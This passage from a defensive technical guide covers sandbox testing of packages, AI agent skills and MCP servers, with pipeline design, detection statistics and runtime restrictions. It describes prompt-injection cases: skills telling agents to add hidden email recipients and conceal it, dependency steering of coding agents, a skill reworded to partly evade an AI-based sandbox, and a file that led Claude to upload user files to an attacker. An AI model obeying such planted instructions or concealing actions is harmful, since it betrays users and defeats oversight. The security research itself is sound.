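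Somebody has to write each rule and each stand-in service, which is reasonable for email but slow for a registry with thousands of different integrations. Some misuse would still go undetected. If the server had added the hidden recipient only to certain emails, such as password resets, a single test message would probably have missed it. Sending several realistic kinds of message helps, but the tester still has to guess what triggers the misuse.

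### Harm through words and later choices

A skill can carry out the same theft without any code. Liu and colleagues found an email skill whose instructions told the agent to add a hidden recipient and not to tell the user. They recorded 632 vulnerabilities in the confirmed skills, 532 of them in SKILL.md, the instruction file. Many of those 532 were commands written out in the text, but the team classed 209 of the 632 as attacks on the agent's instructions.

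A simulated mail service would catch the email skill if the agent followed the skill's instructions during the test. Harmful advice is harder to catch because it does damage later, when an agent or user acts on it.

#### Steering an agent towards a bad package

Coding agents sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name, publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trust Me, Import This* that an attacker can also alter ordinary coding skills so that the agent favours a package of the attacker's choice, without waiting for the model to make a mistake. They call this attack dependency steering.

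The team measured how often the chosen package appeared in the agent's answers to ordinary programming requests. For one set of requests, the rate ranged from 35% with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 100% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest of the five models tested. The team did not carry the attack as far as infecting a computer. The models were all open and of modest size by current standards, and the team did not test commercial agents, so the rates for the agents most people use could be quite different.

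A skill that gets the agent to import the wrong package leaves little evidence in a sandbox. The agent writes the program the tester asked for, with the wrong import on one line. The tester expects to see that file in the filesystem comparison, no process touches a canary, and nothing connects to an unexpected address unless the agent also tries to install the package.

In May 2026, the team tested five skills, one made for each model, on eight scanner set-ups. One was SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox from Permiso Security that runs a skill, records the agent's actions, file writes and network requests, and has a language model assess the results. SandyClaw flagged all five skills, as did one agent-based tester. One static scanner rated them as low risk, and the other five set-ups found nothing.

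The team then revised one skill using SandyClaw's stated reasons. The verdict fell from "malicious" to "suspicious", and the runtime result became benign. The revision also weakened the attack, lowering its success rate from about 90% to 66%. The skill only partly evaded detection, since a "suspicious" verdict could still prompt a careful service to review it. It is also unclear how much the sandbox contributed to the original detections, because the language model may have flagged the attack from the text alone.

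A more direct test is to give the agent a set of ordinary coding tasks with and without the skill, then compare the packages that it chooses. Any package that appears only with the skill needs checking. If the skill steers the agent in a share *p* of relevant tasks, the chance that *n* independent tasks all miss it is:

```
P(miss) = (1 − p)^n
```

At the 35% rate for Phi-4-mini, a tester who ran ten tasks would miss the steering about 1.3% of the time. If the rate were 5%, the tester would miss it 60% of the time and would need 59 tasks to bring that chance below 5%. The tasks also have to be relevant. The skills in the main experiment replaced a popular Python library for web requests, so a tester who asked only for sorting algorithms could run hundreds of tasks without seeing the steering.

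A tester can narrow the search by reading the skill, listing every package it appears to name, and looking each one up. The steering stopped working entirely when the text gave no usable hint of the package's name, although lightly disguised names still worked. Looking a package up doesn't settle whether an unfamiliar but real package is a bad recommendation, and a harmless package may turn malicious after the test.

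#### Changes that do harm later

Some skills change a setting that has no effect until the agent takes a later step. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alert when an agent's action crosses a security boundary. In one test case, a skill's script added an attacker's server to a project's Git configuration as a place to send code. The agent never pushed code to that server during the test, so the monitor raised no alert.

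A filesystem diff would do better here because it would list the change to `.git/config` immediately. The tester can also continue the session after the skill finishes, with ordinary steps such as committing, pushing to a stand-in server, and building the project. No test can include everything a user might do over the following months, so an unexplained change to a settings file deserves attention even if nothing happens during the test.

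### Hosted servers

A hosted MCP server's code stays on its operator's computers, so a tester can only send requests and examine the responses.

Even listing a remote server's tools is often difficult. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 server addresses from two registries in June 2025, and 76 accepted a connection. Of these, 63 required a login before they would list their tools, six failed in other ways, and only seven were open to an outside scanner. A login protects the server from strangers, but it also prevents a tester without an account from seeing any tool descriptions.

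*Exposed by Design* seems to contradict this. It reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers tested in July 2026 did not use OAuth, a standard login system. Much of the difference comes from the samples. The 2026 study excluded servers that rejected its first request for lack of a login, while 53 of Sohail's 63 servers were on one hosting platform that puts a login in front of its servers. Neither figure is a good estimate for hosted servers in general.

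Outside testing can still find faults. The July 2026 study led to 68 vulnerability reports, although the evidence was often indirect. In one case, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond to a request for an internal cloud address, instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggested that the server could reach the address, but a tester with access to the machine could have observed the connection directly.

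The results also go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers the study had confirmed as working, 193 were unreachable three days later, though some may have been down only briefly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. It also found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions of the servers it followed had changed or disappeared by the latest versions.

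Requesting the tool list twice also works on hosted servers. *Exposed by Design* used this check, with a 30-second wait or a tool call between requests, to find servers that change their tools within a session. The tester can also send the server a fake credential that triggers an alert if anyone tries to use it. An alert weeks later would show that somebody took the credential from the server or from the data sent there. The absence of an alert shows very little, because the operator may have stored the data without using it.

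Some operators of hosted servers publish their source code, and a tester can run a copy in a sandbox. The deployed version may differ from that copy, and the operator can change it at any time without the user noticing. The operator can also treat a test account differently from a paying customer's. Limiting what the agent may send to a hosted server is more dependable than any test of what the server does with it.

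### Why no finite test can prove the absence of hidden behaviour

A malicious package can be identical to a harmless one except for a branch that steals a key when a certain condition holds. If no test meets that condition, both packages produce the same files, traces and responses in every run. A tester who judges only by those results has to give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

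More tests leave fewer conditions untried, but they can't cover them all. Twenty independent yes-or-no features of the environment, such as whether a certain program is installed, give 1,048,576 combinations. Trying each for one minute would take almost two years, even without varying dates, arguments or the order of calls. The formula for steering tasks doesn't help, because it applies to behaviour that appears at random in a share of runs, and an attacker can choose a trigger that will never occur by chance in a test.

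Reading the code as well as running it would settle many cases, since a person can often see what a short program does under every condition. But no method can determine for every program whether it would ever do harm. Suppose a checker could correctly classify any program as harmful or harmless. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, does harm if it is classified as harmless, and does nothing harmful otherwise. Either classification would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Ji and colleagues draw on this classical result when they describe the aim of sandbox testing as mitigating hidden behaviour, not solving the problem.

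Despite this result, testers can still draw firm conclusions about what a restriction blocks. If network isolation works, a package can't upload a key over the network, whatever its code contains. This holds only while the isolation is in place, and most users remove it when they install the package.

Skills add another source of uncertainty, because an agent decides which steps to try. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the evidence can vary between runs, and that one run without malicious behavior is not enough to call a skill harmless. Their complete system, which adds static analysis to the sandbox evidence, still missed 12 of the 80 malicious skills in its test.

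## Running the service and acting on its results

A test covers one version of a package under one set of conditions, but registries accept new versions continually. A testing service has to collect those releases, run them, review the alarms and test again when something changes. Staff time limits the service as much as sandbox quality does, because staff will ignore some alarms if there are more than they can check.

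### From a registry to a verdict

Package Analysis, the project that test-runs new releases inside gVisor, is a well-documented public example. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software. A release passes through five stages:

1. **Feed.** A companion program, described in OpenSSF's *Package Analysis*, watches registries such as npm and PyPI and passes on the details of each new release in a standard format.
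2. **Queue.** A scheduler creates a job for the release, and the job waits until a worker is free.
3. **Worker.** The worker installs, imports and runs the package in a sandbox, recording its commands, file accesses and connections.
4. **Evidence.** A loader copies the results into BigQuery, Google's service for searching very large tables, where anyone can query them.
5. **Review.** People search the table for suspicious behaviour and decide which packages are malicious.

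The queue is necessary because releases arrive in bursts. Vulners, a search site for security flaws, lists an attack in which somebody took over an npm account and published 631 malicious versions of 314 packages in 22 minutes. At one minute per test, a single worker would need more than ten hours, while 64 workers would need about ten minutes.

A worker should test each package in a fresh sandbox and delete the sandbox afterwards, or malware from one test could alter the results of the next. It has to copy the evidence out before deleting the sandbox. Storing the evidence separately from the verdict lets reviewers reconsider old results without rerunning the tests. If they learn that a domain belongs to an attacker, they can use one query to list every earlier release that contacted it. Truong-Le and colleagues also separate evidence from verdicts when they test skills. The agent that runs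 the skill supplies the evidence, and fixed rules score it.

#### The 2022 launch and the project today

OpenSSF announced a prototype in April 2022 and reported that it had identified more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm in one month (Brown and Wheeler, *Introducing Package Analysis*, 2022). Most either had a name similar to a popular package's or copied the name of a company's internal package so that the company's computers might download the wrong one. They typically sent the computer's name to an outside address during installation and did not try to hide this. Brown and Wheeler think most came from researchers seeking rewards for finding security flaws, so the 200 probably include few serious attacks.

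A few of the packages were dangerous. *The Package Analysis Project* (Brown, 2022) describes `discordcmd`, a PyPI package that installed a back door in the Discord chat application and stole the user's login token. It targeted Discord on Windows, but its unusual requests to GitHub, Discord and an address-lookup service still exposed it. Simple database queries could find packages like this. Some used web services that exist to collect messages from test attacks, and the same few domains appeared in packages that had nothing else in common.

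Package Analysis was still active in 2026. An automated check by OpenSSF (2026) on 25 May found 30 code changes in the previous 90 days, but no activity on reported issues, no formal releases and 19 known vulnerabilities. The project is also listed as a source in a malware record from March 2026. Anyone running their own copy should update the vulnerable components first, because the software handles hostile code.

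### Two later designs

Vu and colleagues built Pack-A-Mal by extending Package Analysis. Pack-A-Mal's reports include the system calls that Package Analysis traced but left out. It also supports Java packages and packages for the Linux distribution Wolfi, and it checks recorded behaviour against YARA rules, which are patterns analysts write to recognise malware.

The team tested it on one malicious package, the altered Solana library that stole an SSH key during the demonstration. Their paper gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so it does not show whether the extra evidence finds more malware. They also kept Package Analysis's default time limit of ten seconds. The fake exchange server described earlier took longer than that to download its payload on its first start, so a service should raise the limit.

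SafeDep, a company that scans open-source packages, took the basic idea of Package Analysis but built its own system. SafeDep explains in *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale* that Package Analysis was tied to Google's infrastructure and relied on strace, while SafeDep wanted to monitor packages from the kernel. Each release goes to a static scanner and a sandbox in parallel. In the sandbox, a worker installs the package while Falco, an open-source monitor that uses eBPF, records what happens.

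The system stored 12.5 million events in less than two weeks, and most of them were noise. Harmless packages start compilers during installation, and package managers have background activity that differs between versions. Build tools also send usage statistics to their makers, and SafeDep could not distinguish these reports from malware contacting its operator without inspecting the traffic itself.

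SafeDep's *Catching the Silent Threat* describes a way to filter out routine events. By then the system had recorded nearly 28 million events from more than 380,000 packages, or about 74 per package. SafeDep counted how often each network address appeared and investigated the rare ones, because ordinary installations mostly contact the same few servers.

One rare address led to `eslint-config-airbnb-compat`, an npm package that imitated a popular set of code-style rules. SafeDep's static analysis had not flagged it. Its install script only saved the attacker's address in a settings file and installed the dependencies. One of those dependencies then read the address, contacted the server and ran code disguised as an error message. The malicious behaviour depended on both packages, and a person had to work out the connection.

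This case shows that the method can find malware that a scanner misses, but SafeDep does not report how often it does. The method can also flag small legitimate services, because their addresses are rare too. It would not have flagged postmark-mcp, which sent stolen email through a well-known provider. SafeDep's workers stopped after installation, so they would have missed malware that runs only once the server starts.

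### Handling live malware

A testing service deliberately brings malware into its own infrastructure. SafeDep's design lists the attacks it expected and what it did about each.

| What the malware might do | SafeDep's protection |
|---|---|
| Give its operator a remote command line in the sandbox | None, because SafeDep wants to observe this, but a hard deadline ends the container |
| Break out of its container | A second container around the first |
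| Exploit the host's kernel | Machines reserved for these tests, with no secrets in them |
| Attack other computers on the local network | Network and firewall rules |
| Break out of the virtual machine | None |

Both containers share the host's kernel, so the second adds less protection than it seems to. SafeDep planned to add gVisor. The remote command line in the first row needs an open internet connection, which also puts other people's computers at risk. A service that doesn't need live connections should use simulated ones.

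The workers should run in a separate cloud account that has no access to the company's other systems. They should be able to add evidence to the store but not change existing evidence. Keeping copies of packages is worthwhile because a registry may delete a malicious release before reviewers finish with it. The copies should go into encrypted archives so that people don't open them by accident and ordinary backup programs don't unpack them.

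Text can be dangerous too if AI agents read it. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic wrote a prompt that got Claude Code to steal credentials. Staff later shared the prompt in a Slack thread, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a canary to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A package's log messages and tool descriptions can contain instructions that an AI reviewer might follow. The reviewer should therefore be able to read the evidence and write a report, but should have no credentials and no power to approve a package.

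### The cost of testing every skill

Ji and colleagues' SkillDetonate, which follows marked secrets through a live agent, took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill. Tokens are the small units of text by which most providers charge for language models. Testing all 98,380 skills in the January 2026 study at that rate would require:

```
98,380 × 153 seconds   = 15,052,140 seconds ≈ 4,180 machine-hours
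98,380 × 14,100 tokens ≈ 1.4 billion tokens
```

One machine would take about 174 days, and 64 machines would take less than three. The bill would be about $1,400 for every dollar the model costs per million tokens. A large company could easily afford this once, but repeating it after every update would cost far more.

Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a "cheap pre-filter" because it reduces the work of sandbox testing. In the January study, static analysis narrowed the collection to 4,287 suspicious skills, which SkillDetonate could test in about 182 machine-hours with 60 million tokens.

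In Ji and colleagues' comparison, Cisco's scanner, which uses a language model, took about 21 seconds and 5,600 tokens per skill. Scanning the whole collection with it would take 574 machine-hours and 551 million tokens, far more than the sandbox tests that followed. The scan and these tests together would still take only 18% of the machine time and 44% of the tokens needed to run every skill. A scanner that only matches patterns in the text would use no tokens.

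The larger problem is that the sandbox never runs the packages that the filter removes. If the filter were Cisco's scanner, these would include about 90% of the real malicious skills that Ji and colleagues disguised.

Running every package is possible on a smaller scale. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes a study that ran every skill in its sample without first selecting the suspicious ones. It also mentions two older projects that ran 48,332 browser extensions in 2014 and 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020.

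A service can estimate how much its filter misses by fully testing a random 1% of the skills that the scanner passed. In the January study this would be about 941 skills, which SkillDetonate could test in 40 machine-hours. Even if the sample contained no detectable malware, up to about 300 detectable malicious skills could remain among the 94,093 that passed, at 95% confidence.

### How many alarms are right

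SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of real malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. These figures sound good, but very few skills are malicious, so false alarms can still outnumber true ones. The share of alarms that are right depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-positive rate *f* and the share of skills that are malicious, *p*:

```
share of alarms that are right = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))
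```

The January study confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or 0.16%. After static filtering, the same 157 made up 3.7% of the remaining 4,287. The table applies the formula to 100,000 skills at each rate. The last column uses the much higher rate of about one fifth that Cisco's count suggested for ClawHub.

| | Unfiltered | After filtering | A registry like ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of skills that are malicious | 0.16% | 3.7% | 20% |
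| True alarms | 140 | 3,230 | 17,460 |
| False alarms | 1,997 | 1,926 | 1,600 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 6.5% | 63% | 92% |

Filtering saves reviewers' time as well as computing time. Without a filter, reviewers would have to check about 15 alarms for each malicious skill they found. If each check took 15 minutes, the 2,137 alarms would take 534 hours.

The 63% is probably too optimistic, because Ji and colleagues measured the 2% false-positive rate on ordinary harmless skills. A filter lets through harmless skills that look suspicious, such as password managers and security tools, and these are more likely to cause false alarms in the sandbox too. In the January study, simpler runtime checks flagged 605 of the 4,130 candidates that reviewers did not confirm as malicious, or 14.6%. If SkillDetonate had that false-positive rate on such skills, only 19% of its alarms would be right.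 Some of the 605 may have been malicious, and SkillDetonate's taint tracking should do better than those checks, so the true figure probably lies between 19% and 63%.

The 2% is also uncertain, because three false alarms in 150 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The detection rate is uncertain too, because it excludes 81 of the 703 real malicious skills, whose effects Ji and colleagues couldn't reproduce in a Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate on the full collection would be 77%.

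A service should therefore measure its own rates. It can do this by recording the outcome of every review and regularly adding known malicious packages and suspicious-looking harmless ones to the queue without telling the reviewers.

### Reviewing and publishing a result

A reviewer has to decide whether the package caused the suspicious behaviour and whether it had permission to behave that way. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a tester that bases its verdict on these two questions. For example, a backup tool is allowed to upload the user's files if it advertises that it does.

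The first question is harder to answer for skills, because an agent can do things that the skill never asked for. Truong-Le and colleagues also check where each piece of text came from. If the agent writes that it refused to send a password, a simple search of the log could count that text as evidence of theft.

Once a reviewer confirms that a package is malicious, the service should block the tested version, tell the registry and warn people who have already installed it. Anyone who ran the package with real credentials should replace those credentials. The service can also report the package to OpenSSF's public collection of malicious packages. Reports in that collection appear in the OSV database, and OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* shows how a program can look up a package before installing it.

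Automatic lookups spread mistaken warnings as quickly as correct ones. On 23 May 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) listed a release of FastAPI, a widely used Python web framework, as malicious. The report came from Amazon Inspector, an automated scanning service, and cited an undocumented optional dependency in the release. OSV withdrew the listing nearly three days later.

The false report about FastAPI was one of 157 that OSV withdrew together. According to a summary by Plushcap, the reports entered the database without validation, then interrupted software builds and set off security investigations before the packages' maintainers could respond. An automatic system can safely put a package on hold for a few hours, but a person should check the evidence before the service publicly labels the package malware.

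#### Wording a clean result

If a test finds no harm, the verdict should be "nothing observed under these conditions", followed by the conditions. The word "safe" would cover future versions and untried inputs that nobody has tested. An invented example might read:

> **We observed nothing under these conditions.** On 1 December 2026, we tested version 2.3.1 with the 69 packages in the attached list. We ran it twice in a Linux microVM for four minutes each time, once offline and once with simulated services. We placed canaries in `.env`, `.ssh` and the environment variables. Seven of the nine tools ran; the other two needed an account and remain untested.

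A user who needs one of the two untested tools can see that the result doesn't cover it.

### Testing again after a change

Each new version needs another test, but the reviewer can concentrate on what has changed. In 2022, Brown and Wheeler listed comparing versions as a future goal for Package Analysis, and the project now aims to track how packages behave over time.

The side-by-side test described for postmark-mcp works for any update if the tester compares hosts, files, commands and tool descriptions as well as request fields. Running the old version several times shows which differences are random.

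The old version in this comparison should be the last one a person reviewed, even if several releases have passed since. Otherwise an attacker could introduce harmful behaviour gradually, in changes too small to attract attention.

#### When a fixed version still changes

The tester also has to notice when the code changes without a new version number. Zorz (2026) reports an example in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. James Lagermann, a director at the network security company Corelight, found that an MCP server on an administrator's computer had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named the same exact release throughout.

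The server started through `uvx`, which downloads and runs a Python package much as `npx` does for JavaScript. A package usually accepts a range of versions for each dependency, and `uvx` chose new versions from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography package and the MCP development kit.

The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, but `uvx` did not use it. Testing the first set of packages would therefore have provided little evidence about the fifteenth, and a malicious release of any dependency could have reached the computer without an update to the server.

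Corelight then examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The sample was small and not random, but the problem clearly affects more than one server.

Corelight froze the dependencies of five servers by installing them from lock files with hashes, launching them directly and turning off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their packages matched the original list every time. The `npm ci` command installs from a lock file, and pip's `--require-hashes` option rejects any download without a matching hash.

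Frozen packages also stop receiving security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have chosen that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected one the next morning. A testing service can follow a similar routine by creating a new lock file, testing exactly the packages it lists and releasing them to users only if they pass. Waiting a few days before adopting ordinary updates gives other people time to discover a malicious release, but an urgent security fix shouldn't wait.

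Docker uses a related process for its catalogue of MCP servers. It pins each server to one commit, a recorded state of the source code, and takes each update as a separate proposal. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex review the changes and label the risks, and a person makes the final decision. Pinning the commit doesn't pin the server's dependencies unless the build also uses a lock file, so a server built from a pinned commit can still change, as Corelight's did.

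For skills, Ji and colleagues suggest hashing all the files during the scan and checking the hash before each run. This would detect a skill that unpacks hidden instructions after installation. It would also stop legitimate skills that update themselves, and it wouldn't catch malicious text that the scanner missed in the original files.

### Limits for daily use

Even a tool that passes its test should run with restrictions, because the test may have missed something and an attacker may later manipulate the tool through its input. The test has already recorded which files and hosts the tool uses, and the user can turn that record into limits. Here is how this might work for an invented weather server:

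| Behaviour in the test | Limit in daily use |
|---|---|
| Read its own program files and `~/weather/config.json` | Allow reading these, and block the rest of the home folder |
| Saved forecasts in `~/.cache/weather` | Allow writing only there |
| Contacted `api.weather.example` | Allow this host |
| Contacted `stats.example` to report usage | Block this host and check that the tool still works |
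| Read an access key for the weather service | Supply this key and no others |

The fourth row shows why a person has to review each one. A program that permitted everything it had observed would also permit the package's misbehaviour. Some legitimate actions won't occur during the test, so the sandbox should record what it blocks and let the user add missing permissions later.

#### Anthropic's sandbox runtime

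Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a small program that starts another program with restricted access to files and the network. *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, a third-party guide, describes its main use as confining MCP servers without a container. To use it, the user adds the runtime to the start of the server's launch command. The example in Claude Code's documentation downloads the runtime through `npx` without specifying a version, so the user should pin the runtime's version too.

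The runtime lets the server write only to listed folders and connect only to listed domains, but lets it read anything the user hasn't blocked. If the user forgets to block `.ssh`, the server can read the keys there, and only the network rules stop it from sending them to an attacker. The documentation for Claude Code's own sandbox shows a stricter setup that blocks reading anything in the home folder except the current project.

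Claude Code's built-in proxy checks hostnames but does not decrypt traffic, so it has the weaknesses of hostname allowlists described earlier. According to the documentation, users should run the weaker mode for Docker only if something else provides the isolation. Users of the runtime need version 0.0.16 or later, because 0.0.16 fixed the network bug mentioned earlier.

Claude Code's sandbox covers the scripts that a skill runs as shell commands. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it stop instead. A command that fails because of the sandbox's restrictions may also run again outside it if the user approves, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false.

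#### Seatbelt and Landlock

On a Mac, the runtime uses Seatbelt, a part of macOS that enforces file and network rules on a program and everything it starts. The runtime writes Seatbelt rules for each program and sends permitted traffic through a local proxy, which checks the domain names. The rules are applied with the `sandbox-exec` command, which Apple's manual marks as deprecated, so developers can't be sure how long it will remain available.

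On Linux, the runtime uses bubblewrap, a tool that builds a restricted environment from namespaces. Another option is Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own file access, and that of any programs it starts, without root privileges. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a developer guide, describes Seatbelt, Landlock and bubblewrap as suitable foundations if the developer connects them correctly.

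Landlock's TCP rules filter connections by port, not by host. A rule that allows port 443 for the weather service would also allow connections to every other HTTPS server on that port, so a developer who uses Landlock still needs a proxy or firewall to restrict destinations.

#### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes run a whole coding agent in a microVM, which also confines any skill scripts the agent runs. Local MCP servers run on the host, so they need the sandbox runtime or a container of their own.

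By default, the agent can change the user's project folder directly. Docker offers a `--clone` option that gives the agent a private copy and makes the original read-only. The default network rules include broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many unrelated services, so users should remove the entries they don't need. Programs and settings inside the microVM survive a restart, so any harmful change there remains until the user deletes the sandbox.

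If the user's SSH agent is running on the host, Docker also connects it to the sandbox's microVM. The agent signs login requests without revealing the private key, so a malicious skill couldn't copy the key. The skill could still use the key to log in to another computer while the sandbox was running, if the network rules allowed the connection.

#### Supplying credentials separately

A tool can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a token with limited permissions for each session. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's login.

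This protects the user's credentials but not necessarily the user's files. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so its network rules allow those connections. An outside researcher reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of permitted destinations.

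Anthropic changed the proxy so that it accepts only requests with the session's token. The company now treats permitting a domain as permitting everything the domain offers. For the weather server, the equivalent would be a proxy that adds the user's weather key to each request, rejects any other key and permits only requests for forecasts. If the server tried to upload a file to somebody else's account with the same weather company, the proxy would block the upload.
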